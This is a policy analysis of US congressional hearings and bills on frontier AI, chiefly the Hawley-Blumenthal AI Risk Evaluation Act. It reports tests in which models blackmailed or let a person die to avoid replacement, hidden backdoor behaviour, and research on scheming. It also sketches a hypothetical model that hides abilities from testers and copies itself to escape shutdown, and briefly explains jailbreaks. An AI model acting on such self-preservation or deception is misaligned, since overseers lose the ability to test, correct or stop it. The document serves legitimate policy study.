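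By Clark's forecast, that would have left Congress roughly six months to write and pass a law before powerful AI arrived. The blogger thezvi found this answer "super frustrating" and thought Clark should have said yes, since Congress can start work on requiring tests before anyone settles exactly what they contain. That seems right. Romney's bill would have ordered an agency to design the evaluation within a year, which is a normal way to legislate on a technical subject. Clark had a point that a bad test could waste everyone's time, but Congress could address that by letting experts revise the tests.

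Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, brought up the administration's proposal to cut up to a fifth of the workforce at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. When she asked Clark whether such agencies needed more money, he praised their work on standards and measurement but avoided criticizing the cuts.

### Thomas Mahnken's warning about delay

Thomas Mahnken, who led the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, was the witness most worried that the United States would move too slowly. He said it could lose if it took "counsel of our fears" and let China overtake it, or if it carelessly let China keep taking its data and inventions. When Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down, Mahnken answered "Absolutely" twice.

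Mahnken suspected that nobody in China was having a parallel conversation about the risks, but he offered no evidence. China had signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Chinese officials therefore knew about the concern, which matters for whether Beall's dialogue would have Chinese participants. Signing the declaration doesn't show that Beijing would slow down for safety's sake.

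He was open to some regulation. When asked what mistakes Congress might make, he first named letting the free market rule, then overregulation. He also described a danger that doesn't depend on superintelligence. Chinese commanders, he said, might trust an AI-generated battle plan that was presented as perfect and start a war they could not win.

### Bills on China, and a bill on AGI

Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the committee, used the hearing to promote the Chip Security Act, which he and others had already introduced. The bill would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are after they are sold, and companies would have to tell the government about any diversion they detected. That day, he and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, also introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian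 AI models.

Neither bill would address what an American model might do. The Chip Security Act could still help guard against loss of control, because any agreement to limit the training of dangerous systems would depend on knowing where the chips are. But Moolenaar defended it as a way to stop smuggling, and Beall discussed it the same way when Moolenaar asked him about it. In September, the bill was before the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

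The select committee took up Chinese theft again in April 2026, at a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", according to Carson's *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement*. One witness, Mahmood (2026), told members that China's weaknesses in capital, talent and chips were pushing it to compete through illegitimate means.

In his opening statement, Krishnamoorthi played a film clip of humans fighting what he called a "rogue AI army", said this nightmare should be a wake-up call for Congress, and argued that no AI, American or Chinese, "should be released until we know it is safe". He said he was also working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people.

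Taken literally, Krishnamoorthi's proposal was one of the most demanding any member had put forward. It would presumably require the kind of government approval before release that Altman had called disastrous in May. But Krishnamoorthi did not explain how anyone would establish that a system was safe, and as thezvi pointed out, nobody knows how to ensure that AGI is aligned with human values. Depending on how strict the bill was, it might therefore have banned AGI altogether or let companies vouch for the safety of their own systems.

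Compliance with human laws is just as hard to define. Courts cannot fine or imprison a model, so the bill would have had to hold someone else responsible. Krishnamoorthi could have chosen the developer, the company using the model or the person giving it instructions, and each choice would have produced a very different law. Without a published text, it is impossible to know what he intended. The AGI Safety Act is best treated as a statement of concern by a senior Democrat, since there was never a bill for his colleagues to support or oppose.

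### Four members on losing control

Krishnamoorthi returned to the subject in his questions, asking Clark about another Anthropic experiment, in which an AI system chose to let a person die to prevent its own replacement. Clark first said that Anthropic tests models in extreme, edge-case scenarios and studies what they do. When Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes or no, Clark said "Correct."

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the blackmail test in Clark's newsletter and asked whether he should worry that his computer could turn on him and use his banking data. Clark said no, because AI companies do this kind of research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then act differently. Clark said that researchers had shown how to build such hidden behavior into a model, and that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month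 to test a model for it. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

Publishing a study of a fault warns people about it but doesn't fix it, and Clark conceded that the country would need to make sure companies kept publishing. Clark's claim was stronger as a comparison with China, where he thought outsiders would not learn about the same faults, but that comparison didn't answer Dunn's question about his own computer.

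Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that programmers used to write each rule a program followed, whereas an AI system in effect writes its own. He understood that such systems would soon do their own research and development, sometimes in ways "that we can't control". He asked how America could use this ability and keep Chinese systems from acquiring it.

Clark answered that nobody would want an AI system to design its successor if it occasionally tries blackmail. Beall said that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, and compared the process to alchemy. Moran also asked which red line the country could not let China cross. Beall placed it at the point where an AGI-level system could take charge of its own development and build its successors, and said the government had to be testing systems by then.

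Moran absolutely agreed, then said that America had to win the race. These statements are hard to reconcile. If the danger begins when AI takes over its own development, it begins in an American laboratory as well as a Chinese one, yet Moran's question assumed that America should go ahead. He remained interested in the issue, however, and later led a bill with Ted Lieu that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most advanced systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

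Of the members, Tokuda came closest to applying the concern to every country alike. She said that companies still struggled to manage today's models, which were probably the simplest people would ever have to manage. She then asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with.

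Tokuda's question was probably the best of the morning, because it treated superintelligence as a possible opponent of both the United States and China. She had spent most of her five minutes on agency budgets and on who should pay for AI infrastructure, so she had to ask the witnesses to reply in writing.

### Superintelligence as a prize

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, drew nearly the opposite conclusion about superintelligence. He said the first country to reach it would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else, so America should pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He spent much of his time on electricity, noting that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with a little over 50 in the United States.

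The argument works only if the winner can control what it has built. Torres did not defend that assumption, and Clark did not challenge it when Torres asked him about the Manhattan Project comparison. Clark said only that the AI frontier, unlike the atomic bomb, had been created by private companies, and that America would want the most powerful systems built at home under its own security protections.

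Johnson took the danger seriously but struggled with what to do about it. He said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many committee members, but he mainly concluded that America had to win, and he thought that safety and speed conflicted. Clark replied that people buy cars more readily because they have seat belts and airbags, and argued that safer AI would likewise help American companies sell more of it.

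That is true of faults that bother the customer. A business will pay extra for a model that doesn't invent figures in its accounts. It has less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people, and a company that delays a release for months to rule one out may lose sales to a competitor. thezvi agreed with Clark that safety and usefulness mostly go together for now, but expected much harder tradeoffs later. Johnson said he wanted to believe Clark, then put the question to Mahnken, who gave the answer Johnson had feared.

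Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit what America's adversaries could do with AI "at the extremes". He was thinking largely of autonomous weapons, which he had written about in *The Boston Globe* two years earlier. He worried much less about American companies, which he thought were following good norms on their own.

When Moulton asked which norms should be non-negotiable, Mahnken said the world was very far from such an agreement. Beall suggested that the United States work out what it wanted on nuclear stability, lethal autonomous weapons and superintelligence, but Moulton's time ran out before Beall could explain the point about superintelligence. A Geneva-style agreement would suit autonomous weapons better than superintelligence, because it governs how states behave in war. Preventing loss of control would mean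 limiting what companies build in peacetime, with inspections more like those for nuclear material.

### How much the hearing shows

Four members treated AI almost entirely as a contest with China: Torres, Moolenaar, and two Iowa Republicans, Ashley Hinson and Zach Nunn. Hinson also asked Clark how Anthropic managed conflicts of interest, given that some of its staff had come from the Biden administration and from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Her question suggests that some Republicans had come to see concern about catastrophic risk as a reason for suspicion.

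The other six speakers fit neither group. Darin LaHood asked about the state moratorium, André Carson about propaganda, Shontel Brown about workers, and Khanna about mandatory testing and jobs. Johnson and Moulton clearly thought AI could be dangerous, but neither talked about a system escaping its makers' control. A looser definition that included them would raise the count from four to six.

Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster whom thezvi quoted, called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said the members' awareness "would have been unthinkable just months ago". By contrast, Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reported that members of both parties were adamant that America should lead the AI revolution.

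Wildeford's claim is too strong, because two earlier hearings of Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee were at least as serious about AGI. In July 2023, leading computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell warned the subcommittee about losing control of AI more capable than people. In September 2024, former OpenAI insiders testified about how soon AGI might arrive.

The June hearing showed that concern about losing control of AI had reached members who had not made AI safety their cause. They sat on a committee about China, and two of the four who raised loss of control were Republicans, from Florida and Texas. Two of the witnesses, Beall and Clark, deserve some of the credit because they had described the danger before the questions began. It is hard to tell how many of the four would have raised it if all three witnesses had been like Mahnken. thezvi noted that most of the talk was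 still about beating China, but called the hearing "a start."

### Two hearings of the House Oversight Committee

Three weeks earlier, on 5 June, the House Oversight Committee had held a hearing on the government's own use of AI, according to the committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who presided, said AI could save taxpayers a lot of money and praised Trump for repealing Biden's AI order. Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts, speaking for the Democrats, then moved to subpoena Elon Musk over his work for the administration, and the members argued about procedure.

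Before the China hearing, Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, had put into the record "Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming", a report by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Scheming here means that a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from people. A staff member may have chosen the report, but its inclusion shows that the research was already reaching Republican offices.

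Mace's subcommittee on technology went much further on 17 September. The most forceful witness was Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), he testified that the length of the tasks AI agents could perform had been doubling every four to seven months, and that he expected AI to start improving itself sooner than many people realized. Defense One (2025) quoted his remark that the inventor Ray Kurzweil's old prediction of human-level AI by 2029 looked "dead on", but noted that not all technologists agree with the date.

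Mace asked Hammond what worried him most about reaching that point. He said it was "that we lose control in some manner", either over the systems themselves or over the spread of abilities that institutions couldn't cope with. Mace responded with the example of hackers getting into every power grid in the world at once, which moved the discussion from loss of control to misuse. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, invited by the Democrats, was far more skeptical of AGI and existential threats, and wanted Congress to deal with fraud, bias and lost jobs.

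Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, quoted the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 prediction that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He left out Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Burlison later asked how people could give AI values when they could not agree on what free speech means. Hammond said this was an unsolved problem, especially for systems that act on their own. Burlison then moved on to privacy.

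Only six members attended. Two Republicans, Mace and Burlison, prompted the discussion of control, while the two Democrats, Brown and Suhas Subramanyam, asked mostly about work and inequality. Hammond wanted the government to monitor frontier models in real time, get early access to new developments, and fund research on controlling the models. Like Beall and Clark in June, he did not ask Congress to let the government block a release.

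## What the Hawley-Blumenthal evaluation bill would do

Hawley introduced S. 2938 on 29 September 2025, twelve days after Hammond testified, with Blumenthal as his only cosponsor at the time. The bill would require developers of the largest models to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million a day in penalties. The bill would not let the department block a dangerous model, so any developer that cooperated could release its model regardless of the test results.

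The bill is mainly a way to collect information, with a penalty for withholding it. The official text, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), contains no safety criteria and no approval step. Some early press reports described a stronger bill. Nextgov wrote that developers could not deploy a model until it met required safety criteria, and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) described "testing and approval" before deployment.

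### Which models the bill covers

The bill applies to any "advanced artificial intelligence system", which it defines as an AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Biden's order and Romney's bill used the same threshold.

Companies rarely publish how many operations they use to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations and xAI's Grok-3 at about 4.6 × 10^26. The bill would therefore cover Grok-3, at 4.6 times the threshold, but not GPT-4, at a fifth of it. Either estimate could be wrong by a factor of four without changing which model is covered.

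Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 licensing framework used GPT-4 as its example, and their 2025 bill sets the threshold well above that model. No released model had crossed this threshold when Romney introduced his bill, but xAI released Grok-3, which did, two months later.

The threshold would also miss some very capable models. DeepSeek reported that it trained the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and that the model uses 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a thirtieth of the threshold, yet the model came close to the best American systems of its day.

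Counting parameters instead would not have captured R1, which has 671 billion in total. An earlier Senate bill's definition of frontier AI, which appears in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Department of Energy AI Act*, includes models with more than a trillion parameters.

The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. A joint resolution goes through the same steps as an ordinary bill, and the text does not exempt this one from the Senate's 60-vote rule. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* suggests that this procedure would keep the threshold up to date. That seems optimistic, since the Secretary can already ask Congress to change a law. In practice, the procedure stops the department from extending the program to smaller models on its own. That should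 reassure small developers, but the threshold will probably fall behind the technology if changing it takes an act of Congress.

### Who counts as a developer

A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced AI system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The bill does not exempt small companies, universities or nonprofits. Very few organizations can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, but many could retrain a free model of that size. A startup that did so might become a covered developer, depending on how a court interpreted "substantially".

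The definition also includes people who take steps to start a training run, so a company could have duties before its model exists. This fits awkwardly with the definition of an advanced AI system, which refers to computing power already used in training. The bill is presumably meant to cover companies planning a run above the threshold, but its wording does not quite cover them.

The bill does not require developers to register or to tell the department when they cross the threshold. It has no equivalent of the reporting duty in Biden's order. The department could demand materials only from covered developers, so it would first need reason to think a company was covered. If a company claimed that its model had used 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, the department would have no express power to audit the claim.

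### What developers would have to hand over

The department could request the system's underlying code, training data, weights, "interface engine or other implementation", detailed information about its training and architecture, and anything else it needed to carry out the program. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* correctly reported that developers would provide the information if the department requested it. Some other accounts implied that every developer would have to submit it before every release.

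This is much more access than the government would have had under Romney's bill, which left developers to run the tests themselves. Under S. 2938, the department would run its own tests, and having the weights would make those tests considerably better. Testers who can only chat with a model see how it behaves with its safeguards on, but with the weights they can retrain it to stop refusing requests, as a thief would after stealing it, and then see what it is able to do. The training data could show whether the model had been trained on the test questions.

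The drawback is that the department might end up with copies of several of the world's most valuable and dangerous models, and the bill sets no security standard for storing them. Coyle (2025), an analyst of chemical facility security, added in *Review*, a commentary on the bill, that nothing would limit the department's sharing of the information, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records.

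As Coyle notes, the text has no confidentiality clause, but other laws would partly protect sensitive information. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and classified material, and federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorization commit a crime. Theft by a foreign government seems the more serious danger. The Energy Department is probably better prepared for it than most agencies because it protects nuclear weapons secrets. It also runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, which Biometric Update considered a practical reason for choosing it.

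### A model could fail and still go on sale

The bill would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with its two duties for developers. Developers must participate in the program and provide materials on request.

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sends the department the weights on request. A red team finds that the model hides its abilities from testers and tries to copy itself to another server in response to a planned shutdown. The department sends the company a formal report on these risks and recommends ways to contain them. Because the company has participated and handed over everything the department requested, it may release the model immediately without fixing anything.

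Romney's bill included a power to prohibit a release, but only for its five listed threats. S. 2938 also covers loss of control and deception, but would not let the government prohibit a release. A law meant to keep uncontrollable systems off the market would need both the power to prohibit and the wider list of dangers. A model bill combining the two was already circulating in Washington, promoted by Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Under that bill, private auditors would check frontier systems, and a small government office could block a release if it found the audit unsatisfactory.

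Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called S. 2938 "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason. The best argument that the bill does create a veto is that its text does not specify what participating involves. It also sets no deadline for the department to finish testing and gives developers no way to appeal. A Secretary who disliked a model could keep asking for more materials, or could claim that participation lasts until the tests are over. A company that released its model anyway would risk penalties of $1 million a day.

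The bill would therefore let the department delay a release, which is a real flaw. Romney's bill handled this better by setting a deadline for reviews and giving companies a right of appeal. But the power to delay a release probably would not let the department veto one over bad results. A company that had answered every request could argue in court that "participate" does not mean "pass". It would probably win, because judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024.

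There is a reasonable case for mandatory testing with no pass mark, because nobody has agreed what score would make a frontier model safe to release, and the bill's stated purpose is to give Congress the evidence it needs to regulate. Hawley and Blumenthal reversed the order that Clark had suggested to Khanna in June by requiring companies to take the tests while the government was still learning how to interpret them. Companies therefore could not delay the process by refusing to take part. The bill's weakness is that if a very dangerous model turned up in the first year, the department could warn Congress, but Congress would have to pass another law before the company released the model.

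### Models that stay inside the company

The ban applies only when a developer provides access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", which expressly includes releasing it as open source. The wording is a little clumsy for commercial chatbots, because their developers usually keep the weights and let customers send in questions. A court would probably reject the argument that such a system never leaves the developer's custody, since that would exempt most of the products the sponsors had in mind.

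A bigger gap, which Romney's bill also had, is that the deployment ban doesn't cover use inside the company. A developer could use a model to design its successor for a year without the ban ever applying. Yet if a system crossed Beall's red line by taking charge of its own development, it would most likely do so on the company's own computers, months before any release.

The duties to participate and to provide materials apply to anyone who counts as a developer, even if they have released nothing, and the fine applies to those duties as well as to the ban. The department could therefore ask for the weights of an unreleased model and fine a company that refused, but it could not order the company to stop using the model.

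The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, reads the bill differently. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the bill but argues that it creates no disclosure requirements before training begins or before a company uses a system internally. MIRI is right that a company would not have to report a new training run unless asked, and officials can't ask for a model they have never heard of. But the department would have the power to ask, and it would learn a lot by requesting regular updates from the handful of companies at the frontier.

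MIRI also points out that the bill does nothing about superintelligence built in other countries. As written, the bill would apply to a foreign model only if someone deployed the model in American commerce. MIRI suggests that the Secretary's required plan for permanent oversight include ways for the government to gain assurance about foreign developers, most likely through agreements that inspectors could verify.

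### What the fine would cost

Under S. 2938, a person who breaks either the participation duties or the deployment ban "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day", an amount that was the maximum in Romney's bill. S. 2938 has no prison penalty.

The minimum fine doesn't support Biometric Update's judgment that the penalty is high enough to hurt even the largest companies and stop them from treating it as a cost of doing business. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI expected revenue of about $13 billion for the year.

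| Length of violation | Minimum fine | Share of $13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $30 million | 0.2% |
| One year | $365 million | 2.8% |

OpenAI's revenue at that rate was more than $1 billion a month. If releasing a model a month early raised that month's sales by 3%, paying the minimum fine would be cheaper than waiting. That percentage would fall as the company grew, because the bill sets the minimum fine in dollars rather than as a share of revenue. But a few weeks of fines could ruin a university or a startup that had modified somebody else's model.

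The fine has no upper limit, so a company that openly defied the law might owe far more. The text leaves open who would set the amount and on what basis. The pressure on a large developer to comply would come mostly from the prospect of a much larger fine and from other concerns, such as its federal contracts.

### What the tests would look for

The program's main task would be to estimate how likely each advanced AI system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition includes loss-of-control scenarios, scheming behavior, threats to critical infrastructure, and the risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or another adversary of the US government will use the system as a weapon. It also includes a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", and attempts to cause any of these incidents.

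Some of these categories are much easier to test than others. A red team can check in a week whether a model will help plan an attack on a water system, but not whether it will erode the labor market, which depends on what millions of employers do with the model. The weapons category covers enemies of the government, so it might not include a lone person who wanted to spread a disease for private reasons, although the department could probably treat a serious plot as a threat to critical infrastructure.

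The bill defines scheming as behavior by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, such as hiding its true capabilities and objectives or attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. Researchers use the word in a similar way. Scheming complicates any testing program because a model that schemes may also behave well when it recognizes a test. The bill would have the program arrange "blind model evaluations" where feasible. It doesn't define them, but the most valuable tests for this problem would be ones that a model could not distinguish from ordinary use.

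The program would also have to test models with attacks at least as effective as the jailbreaks expected in the real world. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, such as presenting a forbidden request as part of a story. The testers would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated criminals or spies. This standard is sensible but would be expensive to meet.

### An ordinary fault as loss of control

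The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is the broadest in the bill. An AI system has to do only one of seven things to meet it:

- behave contrary to the instructions or programming of its designers or operators;
- deviate from rules they have established;
- alter operational rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- operate beyond the scope they intended;
- pursue goals different from the ones they intended;
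- subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- otherwise behave unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity.

An airline might use a frontier model to answer customers and instruct it never to offer a refund above $100. If the model then offers a customer $400, it has behaved contrary to its instructions and deviated from a rule, and either is enough to meet the bill's definition of loss of control. But the airline has not lost control of the model in the usual sense, because it can apologize, correct the instructions and carry on.

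The definition would mostly exclude traditional software. If a programmer types the wrong overtime rate into a payroll program, the program still follows its programming exactly, and it isn't an AI system under the bill. But the definition does cover the everyday mistakes of chatbots and AI agents.

Harm to humanity appears only in the last of the seven items. A lawyer might argue that the word "otherwise" in that item implies that the first six must also be harmful to humanity. That reading would make the definition much more sensible, but to adopt it, a court would have to add a condition that the drafters left out.

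The bill's broad definition of a loss-of-control scenario would make the results harder to use. Every current chatbot sometimes ignores an instruction, so the likelihood of such a scenario would be close to 100% for every model, and Congress would learn nothing from that number. For the results to be useful, the department would have to separate the trivial cases from the serious ones. It could do so, but the bill does not require it. The broad definition would not expose companies to fines, because the bill penalizes only a failure to cooperate.

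A broad definition has some advantages in research, because small acts of disobedience may be early signs of worse ones and a narrow definition might miss a kind of failure not yet seen. The broad definition would do more damage in a permanent law that imposed duties or penalties for loss of control, and Congress might well copy it into such a law.

### Superintelligence and nationalization

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these characteristics. First, it lets a device or software work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives. Second, it lets the device or software "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. Third, it lets the device or software potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly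 get around human control, with substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

This definition is closer to the usual meaning of AGI than of superintelligence, because a system only has to match people across most tasks and the third part requires only a plausible danger. A system like the one Altman expected before the end of Trump's term might qualify.

The low bar matters because the program would have to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, escape human control or "pose existential threats to humanity". It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures".

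Nationalization means the government takes ownership of a company or its assets. Reason called this part of the bill ominous, and MIRI took it as a sign the sponsors were serious about superintelligence. The department would only write down options, and Congress would have to pass a law to use one. The Constitution would then require the government to pay the owners fair compensation, which could be hundreds of billions of dollars for a leading AI company.

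Still, the nationalization clause is remarkable for a bill with a Republican sponsor. Two years earlier, Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed nothing stronger than a license that the government could refuse. The clause is also less radical than the word "nationalization" suggests, since a government that has thought about the option in advance can reject it for good reasons. If the department waited until a company was about to build an uncontrollable system, it would have to choose among badly prepared options.

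Public ownership would not solve the control problem by itself. Government engineers would know no more than company engineers about how to control such a system. Public ownership would remove the commercial pressure to release the system quickly, but it might replace that with military pressure to develop it before China does.

### Deadlines, and no money

The Secretary would have to set up the program within 90 days of enactment and send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment. The Secretary would then have to update the plan at least once a year. The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

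That schedule leaves about nine months between the start of testing and the first plan, a short time to hire experts, arrange classified facilities, test several models and draw conclusions. The bill also sets no starting date for developers' duties. As written, it would require companies to participate from the day it became law, although the program might not exist for another three months and a court would be unlikely to fine them for not participating before then.

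The bill provides no new funding, as Coyle noted, so the department would have to pay for the program out of its existing budget. The bill also sets no minimum staff size or number of models to test. Trump's Energy Secretary would run the program, in an administration whose policy was to remove barriers to AI. A reluctant Secretary could meet the 90-day deadline with a small office and a few borrowed scientists.

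The first plan would have to summarize the test results, including any signs that models could replicate themselves or automate AI development. It would also have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test data, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically and continuously. Such monitoring would be far more intrusive than anything else in the bill. The plan could also suggest a new agency or more funding.

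This last instruction fits poorly with the bill's stated purpose of basing regulation on evidence. A Secretary who concluded from the tests that licensing was unnecessary would still have to recommend licensing requirements, or read the clause loosely enough to allow recommending none. Coyle was right that the program leaned toward regulation, since the bill revived the 2023 licensing plan as a recommendation due within a year. But his prediction that the program was certain to turn into active regulation was too strong, because it had no budget and an expiry date, and any new powers would need another act of Congress.

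The bill also defines adverse AI incidents but doesn't require anyone to report them. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, has argued that testing before deployment is not enough and that companies should report what goes wrong afterward, according to Biometric Update. A model that behaves well in a laboratory may behave badly once millions of people use it or someone connects it to new tools. California required reports of serious incidents in SB 53, which Newsom signed the day Hawley introduced S. 2938. The federal bill has no preemption clause, so it would have left SB 53 in force.

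### How the sponsors explained the bill

In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, Hawley said that the risks of Big Tech's AI were growing "unchecked and underreported", and that national security, civil liberties and labor protections must not "take a back seat to AI". Blumenthal said that AI companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing, and he wanted a federal body to look for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. Neither senator mentioned superintelligence or nationalization when introducing the bill.

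Hawley emphasized jobs even more in a post on X, quoted by Reason, saying that Congress could not let American jobs come second to AI. The sponsors described the bill somewhat differently to reporters. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) cited a memo that described the program as collecting data on incidents "such as loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries". The sponsors also contrasted the bill with proposals that would take a "hands-off approach" to AI.

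The bill's text is much more about deception, escape from control and superintelligence than about the jobs, rights and careless companies that the senators emphasized in their statements. The most likely explanation is that the sponsors thought jobs and civil liberties would win support more easily. They may also have cared more about those issues and left the details of the testing program to their staff. Blumenthal had said in 2023 that his own nightmare was mass unemployment, and Hawley's complaints about the industry covered much more than catastrophic risk.

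The sponsors also promised more openness than the bill provides. Hawley said the testing would inform "Congress and the American people", and Blumenthal spoke of giving the public the information it needed. But under the bill, the program would offer classified testing, send its formal reports to the developers and submit its plan to Congress. No clause requires the department to publish anything, not even a summary of each evaluation, which would have been possible even with some results kept secret.

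### Who helped shape the text

Hawley's release does not credit any outside group with the drafting. In ARI's announcement, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, MacKenzie welcomed the bill but did not claim that the group had helped write it. The lack of credit is little evidence of whether an outside group was involved. Green-Lowe wrote earlier in 2025 that three congressional offices had accepted his group's edits to their AI bills, and that naming the offices would be a serious breach of Washington norms. Those bills were from the previous Congress, so his account is evidence of how such drafting works, not of who worked on S. 2938.

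The bill's definition of AI closely follows the one in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The threshold of 10^26 operations and the idea of deployment as release outside the developer's custody both appeared in Romney's bill, so the drafters had probably read it. The combination of classified testing, loss of control and use as a weapon matches what Beall requested in June. He may have influenced the senators, or he and the senators may all have drawn on ideas that several advocacy groups promoted in Washington that year.

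## Who supported and who opposed mandatory federal testing

Few outside groups took a public position on S. 2938 in the three months after Hawley introduced it. One advocacy group and one writer at an AI safety nonprofit endorsed it, and a handful of commentators attacked it. Most of the resistance came from opponents of this kind of law who did not mention the bill, including the White House, the main technology trade associations and Ted Cruz, whose committee received it. The committee held no hearing or markup on the bill in 2025.

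### The case for the bill

Brad Carson of ARI, who had welcomed Romney's bill in 2024, also argued for this one. He said in MacKenzie's announcement that Congress has to get serious about oversight if "the innovators in Silicon Valley are right about what they're building" and AI can surpass human intelligence. This argument is more persuasive to a senator who believes the companies' forecasts of AGI than to one who thinks they are marketing and so expects the tests to cost money and find little.

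The endorsement from MIRI came on 7 November, from an author writing in a personal capacity who admitted that the bill would not by itself stop anyone from building superintelligence too soon. The author supported it as a first step that would show mandatory evaluation can work, train officials to assess models, and set a "precedent for imposing costs, even small ones, on AI development when necessary". The author also expected other governments to take the United States more seriously in negotiations once it had oversight at home. That seems right, and it bears on the talks with China that Beall had proposed in June, because a government that cannot inspect its own companies is in a weak position to ask for inspections abroad.

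Others proposed similar measures without endorsing the bill. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, published a plan in September that might require government agencies to red-team AI products before release, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). He had not turned the plan into a bill, and most of it concerned making AI companies pay for retraining and energy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted Congress to require developers of powerful models to disclose how they test and publish their plans for reducing risk before release, as Biometric Update noted. Under his proposal, the companies would still have run the tests themselves.

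### How Cruz's waivers would work

On 10 September, 19 days before Hawley introduced S. 2938, Cruz released a framework for AI policy and a first bill to carry it out, the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750). His main argument was that a Chinese victory in AI could lead to a world order "built on surveillance and coercion" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz*). He listed five priorities, none of which was catastrophic risk or loss of control: helping developers build and innovate, protecting free speech, preventing a patchwork of state laws, stopping AI-enabled fraud, and defending human dignity.

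A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products under relaxed rules for a limited time. The text of the bill, in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), sets out the following process:

1. A company applies to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It names the regulation it wants waived, describes the benefits of its product, and explains how it would reduce foreseeable risks.
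2. Within 14 days, OSTP sends the application to the agency responsible for the regulation. The agency has 90 days to decide and can ask for 30 more. If it misses the deadline, OSTP presumes that it has no objection.
3. If the agency refuses, the company can appeal to the OSTP director, who can approve the waiver anyway.
4. The company signs an agreement to limit the risks and must report any harm to consumers within 72 hours. The waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it four times, for a total of ten years.
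5. Every year, OSTP sends Congress a list of regulations to repeal or amend. A resolution adopting changes from the list gets a fast track through both chambers.

OSTP could also apply for waivers itself and, if an agency turned it down, rule on its own appeal (Kraus 2026, *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*). A public advocacy group quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* called the power to overrule agencies "unprecedented".

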